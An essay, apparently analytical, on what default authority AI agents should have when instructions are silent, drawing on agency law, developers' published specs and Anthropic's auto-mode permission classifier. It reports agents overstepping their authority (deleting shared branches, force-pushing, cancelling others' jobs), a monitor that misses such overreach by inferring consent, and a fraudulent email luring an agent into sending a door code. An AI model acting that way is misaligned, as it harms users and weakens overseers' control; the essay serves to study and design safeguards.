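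An owner can shorten the list of dangers by reducing the agent's access. A prepaid card with £500 on it prevents every way of spending £5,000, including ways the owner has never heard of, so the owner needn't ban each one. The claim that dangers are easier to list is therefore most plausible for an agent with a broad job and narrow access. The owner would be unwise to rely on it if the agent also holds the bank login, the customer database and the code to the back door. Chen and Lin found that most real denylists failed to block what they were meant to block, which is a reason not to depend on one in that situation.

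### Whether an agent shares its principal's freedom

Malone had also argued that the tapping was unlawful because no statute or common-law rule gave anyone the power to do it. Megarry replied that the tapping needed no such authority and was lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". Under this liberty principle, a person may do whatever the law does not forbid. Defenders of default-permit could extend it to agents, arguing that because the owner was free to book the engineer and the agent acts for the owner, the agent was free to do so too.

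*Malone* is an awkward case to build on. Megarry applied the principle to the Post Office and the police, although public bodies usually need positive authority, as in *Fewings*. He was uneasy about the result himself and said that telephone tapping "cries out for legislation". Malone then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. According to the case summary *Malone v The United Kingdom*, the court held that English law did not show the scope of the officials' discretion clearly enough, and so fell below the minimum protection that citizens were due. The court had already said in an earlier case that "a law which confers a discretion must indicate the scope of that discretion", which is also good advice for anyone giving an AI agent general authority.

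British civil servants once made nearly the same inheritance argument. In 1945 Sir Granville Ram, the government's senior legislative drafter, advised that a minister could, "as an agent of the Crown", use any power the Crown had unless a statute prevented it, so the statutes should be read to see what a department may *not* do. The Treasury later extended this into a doctrine that ministers can do anything a natural person can do, unless legislation limits them. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013) called that description inaccurate and said people should stop using it. One of its reasons, that a government spends the public's money while a private person spending lawfully spends their own, applies directly to AI agents.

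Judges have disagreed about this. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed a minister to keep a list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, reasoning that any private person could have kept one. In 2008 Lord Justice Carnwath doubted that reasoning. He accepted that the Crown has the *capacity* to do whatever a private person can, but said that as an organ of government it may use its powers only for the public benefit and for governmental purposes. Another judge on the panel distanced himself from these remarks, which were not needed to decide the case.

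Carnwath's distinction between capacity and proper use seems right for agents, whether or not it is right for the Crown. An owner's legal freedom to do something does not settle whether the owner has allowed the agent to do it. An agent that gives the freezer to a neighbour without permission wrongs the owner, even though the owner could have given it away legally and without wronging anyone.

A recent American case can look like support for inheritance. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's website for its users. In March 2026 a district court found that such access may be illegal when a website prohibits it, even if the user has given permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In August an appeals court vacated the resulting injunction, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's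 computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026).

The ruling is preliminary and concerns access under computer-fraud statutes. The users had asked the agent to shop, so the court did not have to consider an agent that did something its user never wanted. If courts also treat an agent's acts as its user's in other areas of law, users will have more reason to limit what their agents do, since they may be held responsible for it.

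An agent has only the authority its principal gives it. But a principal can give broad authority in one sentence, such as "you may do anything I could lawfully do to keep the shop running", much as the law gives trustees nearly all of an owner's powers to invest. A principal can therefore choose a default-permit rule, but must state that choice.

### When strict grants turn into blanket ones

Suppose the agent refuses to book the repair, accept a substitute for an out-of-stock cheese, or pay a £4 delivery charge, as default-deny requires if the grant covers none of these things. The owner could add three clauses, but might well write "just do whatever you need to" instead. The agent would then have general authority without any of the limits that an owner starting from default-permit would have written.

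The shared passwords and unread requests that Bucci and colleagues describe give some reason to expect this, as does the fact that some users of AI agents approve whole classes of action at once. Governments can tire of narrow lists too. In 2018 Wales replaced its list of granted powers with a list of reserved ones. But that change was deliberate and came with long reservations, so it is a precedent for choosing default-permit carefully and only weak evidence of what exasperated people do.

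The argument also counts only against grants that are hard to amend, not against default-deny as a whole. If the agent can say which permission is missing and the owner can add it in a few seconds, the owner is much less tempted to grant everything. Default-permit can create the opposite pressure, because an owner who loses money under it will add a ban after each loss and could end up with a list that nobody can follow.

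### How to limit a general authority

General authority can be limited by purpose as well as by a list of prohibitions. The agent may then do anything within its abilities that serves the purpose its principal employed it for, except what the principal has forbidden. Giving the freezer away doesn't serve that purpose, so the owner doesn't have to ban it. Canada's constitution combines similar limits, since its parliament may make laws for "peace, order, and good government" on any subject not reserved to the provinces.

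A critic could say that P is really a grant, and that this is default-deny with one very wide entry. The objection has some merit, but in practice the agent is allowed to do things the owner never thought of. The drawback is that the agent must judge for itself what serves the purpose, and it may judge badly.

The shop owner could write:

- **Purpose:** keep the shop trading and its stock fit to sell until I land.
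- **Authority:** anything that serves this purpose, within the limits below.
- **Limits:** spend no more than £500 beyond ordinary orders; do not borrow; do not pay any account the shop has not paid before.
- **Duties:** ask me first if there is time; act without me if stock would otherwise spoil; tell me afterwards what you did and why.
- **Recall:** my deputy or I can withdraw this authority at any moment.

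Limits are more reliable when something other than the agent enforces them. The telephone-tapping warrants in *Malone* had sensible restrictions, including an initial term of at most two months and monthly reviews. But Megarry noted that these were only administrative, so no court could enforce them and the government could change them without warning. A spending limit that exists only in an agent's instructions has a similar weakness, which a limit set at the bank would avoid.

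Under the last line of the grant, the owner can recall the agent's authority, which distinguishes this arrangement from residual power in a federation. An American state holds its residual power in its own right, and Congress cannot take it away by sending a message. The agent only exercises the owner's power; in Grossman and Hart's terms, the owner keeps the residual rights and lets the agent use them for a while. This partly answers the worry that default-permit means giving up control for good. But an owner on a flight can't recall anything, which is why the grant names a deputy, and recalling the authority does not recover money that the agent has already spent.

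Recall also requires the owner to keep paying attention. In the same chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke wrote that good rulers could endanger their people's liberties, because worse successors claimed the same freedom to act as a right. An owner who widened an agent's authority after a good year may not notice that the developer has since replaced the model.

### A true alarm and a false one

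Suppose first that the email about the freezer is true, but the usual engineer cannot come until tomorrow. Even the improved default-deny grant would not be enough, because it allowed the agent to book that firm but not to store food elsewhere. Under the general grant, the agent messages the owner and the deputy, gets no answer, and books the engineer for £300. It then pays the shop's frozen-food supplier £80 to collect the stock and store it overnight. The shop spends £380 and keeps £4,000 of food. Default-permit allowed the agent to take both steps even though the owner had not thought of either.

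Suppose instead that the freezer is working and the email came from a fraudster asking for a £300 deposit to a new bank account. An agent with unlimited general authority might pay it, but this agent can't because of the limit on new accounts. General authority also makes the fraud easier to discover, because the agent can contact the engineer using the details on an old invoice. Under the owner's original grant, it could not send a message.

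But the fraudster could ask for something the owner forgot to protect. Instead of money, the email might request the code to the back door so that the engineer can get in. None of the listed limits covers door codes, and an agent that believes the email could reasonably conclude that sending the code will help save the stock. Under default-deny, the agent could not send the code because the owner never gave it permission to. The owner can add door codes to the list afterwards, but that is the kind of late repair Ranum complained about.

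Whether an agent should act on an emailed alarm it cannot check depends heavily on the worst thing a false alarm can do. In the simple £300 repair, acting on a true alarm saves £3,700. If acting on a false one costs £300, then by a rough calculation acting saves money on average as long as more than 7.5% of alarms are true, or about one in thirteen. If it leads to a £20,000 burglary, more than 84% must be true. The proportion of true alarms will not stay fixed, since fraudsters have a strong incentive to send more false ones to agents that act on them.

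## The case for reading authority from its purpose

On a third view, when an agent's instructions don't cover a case, it should do what it thinks its principal would want, whether that means acting or holding back. The shop owner's instructions didn't mention repairing the freezer or giving a stranger the code to the back door. But anyone who knew why the owner had an agent could have guessed that the owner would want the first and not the second.

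When authority is read from its purpose, the purpose adds powers to the owner's list, which may be short. The common-law rules on implied authority already add powers in this way for human agents. A general authority with a stated purpose works differently, because the owner grants broad power and the purpose limits it.

### What a human agent may infer

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* in 2006. It is the standard American statement of agency law, and courts often follow it, though it doesn't bind them. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. The agent must base that belief on what the principal has said or done.

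Under Section 2.02, this authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean in context. Chief Justice John Marshall read the US Constitution's list of federal powers in a similar way in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819).

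Because the test applies at the moment of decision, authority doesn't depend on how things turn out. If a reasonable agent would have believed the email about the freezer and concluded that the owner wanted a repair, the agent had authority to book one, even if the email was false. A hunch would not have given it that authority, even if the freezer was broken.

This narrows the question for the shop but does not settle it. Keeping frozen goods frozen looks incidental to keeping them in stock. But the owner chose to list three powers, and a reasonable agent might conclude that the owner wanted it to have only those three. Even with a detailed list, the agent still needs judgement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that even when an instruction is detailed and its meaning is clear, the agent "must decide what to do at the time the agent takes action".

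Under another comment on section 2.02, authority is harder to infer when the consequences for the principal are greater. An agent's discretion does not ordinarily cover crimes, gifts of the principal's property, or side transactions with major legal effects, such as a long-term charge over that property. An agent might infer permission to spend £300 on a repair but not to mortgage the shop to pay for a new cold room, although both would protect the stock.

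### Emergencies and the duty to ask first

The law gives agents more latitude in emergencies. Section 47 of the previous Restatement, from 1958, fits the freezer case almost exactly. It applied when an unforeseen situation arose that the agent's instructions did not cover and the agent could not practicably contact the principal. The agent could then do what it reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge.

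The current Restatement applies the same thinking to delegation. Kolt explains that an agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, but may appoint one without it in "emergencies and other unforeseen circumstances" if the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

English law has a related doctrine, agency of necessity, and its leading cases show how much depends on whether the agent could have asked the owner first. In *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived at a station and nobody came to collect it. The railway put it in a livery stable, and the court made the owner pay the bill. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and then a strike delayed a load of tomatoes from Jersey. Some were going bad by the time workers unloaded them at Weymouth, so the railway sold them locally. The owner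 won damages because the railway could have contacted the owner before selling but didn't.

The urgency must also be real. During the First World War, a London fur dealer lost contact with a Romanian customer and sold the customer's skins. In *Prager v. Blatspiel* (1924), the court rejected the dealer's plea of necessity because furs keep well in storage. It also found that the dealer had not acted in good faith.

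The shop's agent would have a strong argument under these cases. Frozen food spoils faster than tomatoes, the owner can't be reached, and the repair costs little compared with the value of the stock. If the owner were only in a meeting, the agent would have to ask first.

English courts have kept the doctrine narrow. It mainly helps people who already have charge of someone's ship or goods, and judges have been reluctant to extend it to strangers who step in. In *Falcke v. Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), a man had paid the premium to keep alive an insurance policy that secured someone else's debt, and Lord Justice Bowen said that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs." An AI agent with a payment login is closer to the railway than to a stranger, because the owner chose to put it in charge of something.

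### Consent that nobody gave

An agent that does what its principal would want relies on hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would have given if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Even if I would have sold you a painting for £100 on Monday, you can't take it on Tuesday and leave £100 on the table. My willingness to sell on Monday may be evidence that the price was fair, but I never agreed to the sale.

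Doctors face this problem whenever a patient is unconscious, and two Canadian cases show when courts have let them go beyond what the patient agreed to. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it, believing it endangered the patient's life. The patient sued and lost. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean found fibroid tumours and tied the patient's fallopian tubes to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. The court ruled for the patient. She might well have agreed to the procedure, but the doctor could have waited until she woke up to ask.

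A known refusal also overrides what most people would want. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario appeal court upheld damages of $20,000 against a doctor who gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness. The transfusion may have saved her life, but she was carrying a card she had signed to refuse blood.

These cases partly answer Dworkin. Hypothetical consent doesn't replace a real answer, but it can guide someone who has to act before a real answer is available. An agent that follows the cases would act on hypothetical consent only when waiting would do serious harm, and never against a wish the principal has already expressed. It would not have a general licence to do whatever the owner would probably like. It couldn't repaint the shopfront while the owner is on a plane, even if the owner would love the colour, because the painting can wait until the plane lands.

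### A babysitter with a credit card

The best-known recent example of reading an instruction by its purpose is *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that a statute letting the education secretary "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency did not authorise a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed and wrote separately to defend the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation before an agency exercises powers of vast economic and political significance. She argued that the doctrine reflects common sense about how people delegate.

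In Barrett's example, a parent leaves a babysitter in charge of young children for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett accepted that the trip might fit the parent's literal words, but highly doubted that it fitted a reasonable understanding of them. Permission to spend money on fun normally covers an ice cream or a film. A parent willing to approve such a big trip would have said so more clearly.

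Barrett then listed facts that might change the answer. The parent might have left park tickets on the counter, shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend's entertainment. Facts outside the parent's instructions might also matter, such as whether the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before or was their grandparent.

So on Barrett's account, the same instruction can give two babysitters different authority. An AI agent that has worked in a shop for three years and seen the owner approve every repair under £500 has better grounds for booking the engineer than one that started this morning.

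The legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Daniel Walters and Brian Slocum tested the example on ordinary Americans in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024). They gave participants versions of Barrett's story in which the babysitter used the card for modest purchases such as pizza and a film, for the amusement park trip, or for a visit from an entertainer with a live alligator. Most participants did not think the trip broke the parent's instruction.

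The result weakens Barrett's claim to speak for common sense, but it doesn't show that the trip was a good idea. People can think the trip complied with the instruction and still think the parent would have preferred a phone call. A survey average also doesn't show what the particular parent who hired the babysitter wants.

The disagreement is troubling for anyone who hopes that agents can fill gaps in their instructions by being reasonable. The instruction was one short sentence about a familiar situation, yet a Supreme Court justice read it differently from most of the people surveyed. A developer could train an agent to adopt either reading, and the parent would not know which one it had learned until the card statement arrived.

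### From human agents to software

Kolt applies agency law to AI agents through an example from Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the products, the customers or the acceptable sales methods. The agent could not start if it were limited to what the user had listed, but it might use dubious methods to make a profit if it were free to do anything the user had not banned. Kolt concludes that AI agents will have to interpret their instructions and exercise discretion, as human agents do.

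Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who points out that a principal may deliberately leave a question open because the agent's training will put it in a better position to answer later. On this view, authority develops through repeated interpretation and contact between principal and agent. The agent sometimes has a duty to ask for clarification, although each question takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save by delegating.

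Human agents must also fill gaps in their instructions loyally. The law forbids them to exploit an ambiguity to benefit themselves or a third party without the principal's consent, so the principal needn't explicitly ban every form of self-dealing. Without that duty, an agent could read "reorder stock" as permission to order from a cousin.

It is less clear that AI agents have this loyalty. Kolt finds limited though growing evidence that they pursue their own interests, but the companies that build the most advanced agents are for-profit, and their interests can differ from the user's. For instance, an agent might use a customer's confidential information to train new models. Kolt suggests adapting a rule from privacy scholarship so that the law would presume an agent disloyal until it explained how its actions served the user.

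Agency law applies to software only by analogy, because the Restatement requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. Under section 2.01, an agent's authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt calls it challenging and controversial to determine what an AI agent believes. Principals can avoid part of that difficulty by asking whether a reasonable person with the same emails and instructions would have drawn the same conclusion. But the law gives human agents discretion partly because it can hold them to account for using it badly. Dismissal and lawsuits don't deter software, and Kolt doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

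### How three developers fill the silence

If an owner writes no rule for cases the instructions don't cover, the developer's training supplies one. Three large developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and the documents treat these cases differently.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a few fixed rules, most of them prohibitions, and "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the people who configure and use the model. This residual power belongs to those people, not to the model. The model should consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording, and assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. If somebody pastes in an error message with no instruction, the model should infer that they probably want an explanation.

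OpenAI is much stricter about actions. The model may pursue goals only in ways that the instructions directly state or logically dictate. For example, it may advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. For longer tasks, the user and the model must share an understanding of which subgoals the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a scope that includes a nonstop flight, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline.

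Within that scope, the model may fill in details, but it should keep side effects small and prefer steps that it can undo. It may not act outside that scope, even if the action seems to be in the user's best interest, and "No exceptions apply". If the model needs more authority, it must tell the user and seek approval. The list of changes for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention this rule.

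OpenAI's approach therefore comes closest to default-ask, with implied authority for details. It has no counterpart to the law's emergency rule, so when nobody answers, it works like default-deny. Suppose the owner and the agent had agreed on a scope limited to orders and invoices. A human employee could probably have booked the engineer, but a model following OpenAI's rule would message the owner and, if nobody replied, let the food thaw. The same release notes allow the scope to be set by "explicit or implicit agreement", so an owner who asked the agent to run the shop might have implicitly agreed to repairs.

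Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. If a business's instructions don't address a case, Claude should lean towards being helpful within the spirit of those instructions. It should avoid high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. It should also take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

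Of the three, this is the closest to reading authority from its purpose, and it leans towards default-permit. The default matters because the owner, if asked, might say yes, no, or "I'd have to look into it". That last answer stops an agent that may do only what its principal would approve, but not one that must avoid only what its principal would prohibit. Imagining the principal's answer can therefore leave a question open, just as a written grant can, and somebody still has to choose a default. In Claude's case, the instruction to pause before destructive steps covers some of the cases where that choice matters most.

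Both tests allow the freezer repair, since few owners would refuse it. Both should also stop the agent from emailing the door code, if the agent realises that most owners would want someone to check who was asking.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct gives the model the least discretion. It ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

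That puts Microsoft closest to default-deny, although its rule for what an agent should do when another rule blocks the way doesn't quite cover cases where the instructions are silent. Nobody forbade the freezer repair, so an agent that books it isn't working around anything. Microsoft ranks control above completion, which suggests that the agent should hold back or ask, but a shop owner would want that stated outright.

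### When an agent infers too much

An agent that may infer consent will sometimes infer it wrongly. Suppose the shop's agent meets 40 cases a week that its instructions don't cover and judges the owner's wishes correctly in 95% of them. It will still do the wrong thing twice a week, or about 100 times a year. Even an agent with a good record may lack a crucial fact, such as that the freezer's warranty becomes void if anyone but the manufacturer opens it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one reason for writing explicit rules, since a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

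The errors may also tend toward assuming too much authority. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent that needs an extra power to finish has a reason to conclude that its principal would have granted it. A fraudster can exploit the same tendency by inventing an emergency in which a sensible owner would grant that power.

Wrong inferences are also hard to prove. An owner can check the agent's actions against a list of granted powers, but if the standard is what the owner would have wanted, the owner has to guess what they would have said if asked. Hindsight distorts that guess. An owner who finds £4,000 of sound stock will feel sure they would have agreed to the repair, while one who finds that the engineer was a fraud will feel equally sure they would have refused.

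A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* takes this worry further. If developers catch a model doing something alarming, the model can always offer a complicated justification, and some of the staff will believe it. The company may then never agree that its training has failed. With a model trained simply to obey, there would be a clear line, and people could act together when the model crossed it. *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers* raises a similar concern about undefined moral terms such as "wellbeing" and "fairness". A model with bad aims could choose implausible meanings that permitted actions serving those aims.

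These criticisms are strongest where a model's loyalty is in doubt, because a disloyal agent would use its discretion to hide its disloyalty. They are weaker for a purchasing agent that misjudges which cheese the owner prefers. But even then, an owner who can't tell an honest mistake from an excuse will struggle to decide how much discretion to allow.

The law's own restrictions would help. An owner could write: "If these instructions don't cover something, ask me. If I can't answer before serious loss occurs, take the smallest step that I would clearly want, and spend no more than £400. Never send anyone money, passwords or door codes because a message says it's urgent." The agent would still have to infer what the owner wanted, but only in emergencies, and it could spend only up to a fixed sum. Under the last sentence, it would have to use contact details it already had to find a repair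 firm that bills after the work.

The owner can also test some of the agent's predictions about what the owner would consent to. Before acting, the agent could record what it thinks the owner would say, which of the owner's past words or decisions support that, and why it couldn't wait. Once a month, someone could put 20 of those cases to the owner without revealing what the agent did or how things turned out. If the owner agrees with the agent in 19 of them, there is some reason to trust it with similar decisions. If the owner agrees in only 12, the agent should go back to asking. The method works best for common, minor decisions, since a shop may have to choose substitute cheeses 20 times in a fortnight but deal with a broken freezer only once in ten years.

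## The case for different defaults for different kinds of act

A fourth view is that the owner should sort the acts their instructions don't cover into kinds beforehand and give each kind its own default. The owner would sort them by how much harm they could do, whether anyone could undo them, and who else they would affect. On reflection, most shop owners would want the agent to book a £300 repair without asking, to ask before replacing the freezer, and never to send anyone the door code.

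An agent that infers its authority from its purpose has to predict whether the owner would approve a particular repair. With defaults set by kind of act, it only has to recognise what kind of act the repair is. The case for these defaults depends on this being easier than predicting the owner's answer.

### Selling the house but not giving $500 to a nephew

A power of attorney is a document in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to manage their affairs, often because the principal expects to become too ill to do so. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that the US Uniform Law Commission completed in 2006 and many states have adopted, sets different defaults for different acts. If the document says only that the agent may do everything the principal could do, section 201 gives the agent general authority over a long list of subjects, including land,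 belongings, bank accounts and the running of a business. The agent may then sell or mortgage the principal's house, borrow money, settle a lawsuit or do any other lawful act connected with those subjects.

The same words do not authorise a gift. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) lets an agent make gifts only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. The same rule covers a few other acts, including creating or revoking a living trust, changing who inherits under an insurance policy or pension, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else. The model statute restricts these acts because of the risk to the principal's property and to plans for passing it on, but because they are sometimes necessary, it lets the principal authorise any of them by name.

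If the document is silent, then, an agent with general authority may sell a $500,000 house but may not give a nephew $500. The gravity of an act depends on more than the amount involved. The principal receives the price in a sale but nothing in return for a gift, and a change of beneficiary may not be discovered until the principal is dead. The agent must still act as the principal would reasonably expect, so general authority over the house does not permit selling it on a whim.

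Under the Act, general authority over belongings includes repairing and storing them, so a human agent could book the engineer to repair the freezer and pay for a night's storage in someone else's cold room. The agent would need an express grant of authority to hand the whole job to another agent.

The Act also distinguishes among the powers on the list. Even when an agent has express power to make gifts, the Act by default limits how much the agent may give each person. An agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant may not make gifts to themselves unless the document allows it.

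Requiring an express grant causes a problem when the person who could give it is unable to. A principal with dementia cannot add a power that the document lacks, and a shop owner on a flight cannot answer a message. Under Michigan's version, a court can grant the missing authority. A shop owner can't expect a court to rule on a freezer within hours, but a deputy could grant the authority instead.

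### What makes an act grave

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat gravity and reversibility as separate properties of a task. Criticality, their term for gravity, covers how important the task is and how bad failure would be. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the task's effects, so drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not.

Three Google DeepMind researchers propose giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easily reversed, as long as the agent meets a condition such as holding a current safety certificate or having a good enough reputation. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent would get permission only when needed and for the length of the task, and in some cases a person would have to approve. The proposal is untested, but its logic is clear. Asking about every small,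 reversible step wastes the principal's attention, and a mistake in such a step is easy to correct.

Some systems sort acts mainly by their effect on others. In the personal agent that *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, tools that work entirely inside the agent's own environment, such as its memory, run without approval. Any tool that reaches outside needs consent each time by default. That line is easy to draw, but it requires the same consent for checking a weather service as for emailing a customer.

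*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) comes closer to section 201. Its agents help scientists run workflows, which are large sets of linked computing jobs. A user can switch off confirmation for routine commands, but the agent must still ask before it submits a workflow. General permission doesn't cover submission, the act that matters most, just as it doesn't cover gifts under a power of attorney.

The same tool can be used in ways that are more or less serious. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) ranks each use of a tool by how reversible it is and by its "blast radius", or how much it could affect. The same delete command can therefore rank lower with a narrow filter than with no filter. The recipient can matter as much as the command, since sending code to a team's private repository is routine but sending it to a public one may leak a company's secrets.

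The owner has to sort acts by what could follow from them, including what other people could do next. Otherwise, sending someone the shop's door code would count as small and reversible, because it is free and the owner can change the code in a minute, even though it could allow a serious burglary that can't be undone.

Acts that change the agent's own permissions should be classed among the most serious, even if they do no direct harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) orders twelve classes of action, from those without side effects to those that expand what the agent itself can do. It ranks changing access rights as more serious than even moving money or filing a report with a regulator, because it is irreversible and amplifies every other risk.

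An owner who sorts an agent's acts by whether they can be undone should include waiting among them. Otherwise doing nothing will always look safe, even when it lets frozen food thaw and spoil.

### Three lists and everything that is on none of them

Coding agents already use different defaults for different kinds of act. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its users can write allow rules for actions that need no approval, ask rules for actions that always need it, and deny rules for actions the agent may not take. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad ban. If a user bans every command for Amazon's cloud service, a separate permission to list the files stored there has no effect.

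The lists cover only actions that somebody thought of, and a separate setting determines what happens to the rest. Suppose a developer allows the agent to read and search files and lists nothing else. In one mode, as Anthropic explains, the program refuses any other action that would need approval. In another, the agent can edit files and run any command with the same allowlist. In manual mode, the program asks the user about most such actions.

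The same allowlist can accompany default-deny, default-permit or default-ask, so a manager who concludes from a short list that the agent has little authority may be completely wrong. The real default is how unlisted actions are treated, because that settles every case nobody foresaw.

### How auto mode sorted actions in March 2026

Under default-ask, a user may have to decide on a great many unlisted actions. Anthropic designed auto mode to spare users most of these decisions by having a second AI model judge the actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, sets out the order in which the system dealt with an action:

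1. **Safe tools.** A fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, ran without further checks. So did actions that the user had specifically allowed in advance, but auto mode set aside very broad permissions, such as one to run any command at all.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent could write and change files in the folder it was working on. Programmers usually keep such folders under version control, which records changes so that they can review them and restore earlier versions.
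3. **Everything else.** Commands, web requests, connections to outside services and changes to files elsewhere went to the second model, called a classifier.

The first two steps permit by default acts that change nothing or that a programmer can easily review. Even within those steps, Anthropic's default rules, which the programmer Simon Willison published that month, let the agent delete files within the project but not irreversibly destroy files that had existed before it started.

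The classifier first checked actions against more than twenty block rules, many of which matched the three properties directly. They covered irreversible losses, such as mass deletion of stored data, and interference with others, such as changing shared resources or stopping jobs the agent hadn't started. They also covered weakening security, including changes to the agent's own permissions. The classifier then looked for narrow exceptions. For example, the agent could install software that the project's own files already listed.

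The user's intent came last, and the rule for it was close to default-deny. A request authorised what it stated, and everything the agent chose on its own was "unauthorized until the user says otherwise", even if it served the user's goal. Auto mode would block what the agent did in two incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In the other, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

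The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out because an agent might use them to argue that the user had implicitly agreed. The design resembles the rule in agency law that authority must come from what the principal said or did. It also partly answers the worry that an agent with discretion can always produce a plausible excuse.

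When an action was blocked, the agent learned the reason and usually looked for a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turned to the user, or stopped if there was no user to ask.

### What auto mode caught and what it missed

Anthropic ran the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and the system blocked 0.4% of them. Read literally, the rule on intent would stop an agent from running a test that nobody had mentioned, but the low block rate suggests that in practice the rule matters mainly for actions that are already dangerous.

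Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user had authorised. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, a command that replaces the shared record of the work. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

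The classifier mostly succeeded when it sorted actions by seriousness but failed at judging consent, and more reasoning made the second problem worse. Its first stage was a quick check that leaned towards blocking, and its second reasoned more slowly about whatever the first had blocked. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The second stage removed nearly all the needless blocks, but its reasoning also led it to release some actions that the quick check had rightly blocked.

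Section 201 avoids this mistake because it does not let anyone infer consent to a gift from a general grant. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. According to its documentation from November 2026, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Permission to force-push, for example, is not enough unless the user says which branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user says it is standing.

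For a few acts, even express approval doesn't count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of acts that auto mode's classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants that done must leave auto mode or run the command personally. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defends such limits for any harm that is both irreversible and larger than an institution is willing to bear. It recommends either withholding the permission from the agent or requiring a separate route, with its own authorisation, that no agent controls.

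### Who sorts a new kind of act

Legislators could write the list in section 201 because new ways of giving away property are rare. But AI agents get new tools every few months, and someone has to decide which default applies to each new act.

The developer often sets the defaults. Anthropic revises its lists, sometimes substantially. In March 2026 auto mode's default rules blocked an agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, but by November they allowed it. Both choices are defensible, but a user who had relied on the block might not have noticed that it was gone.

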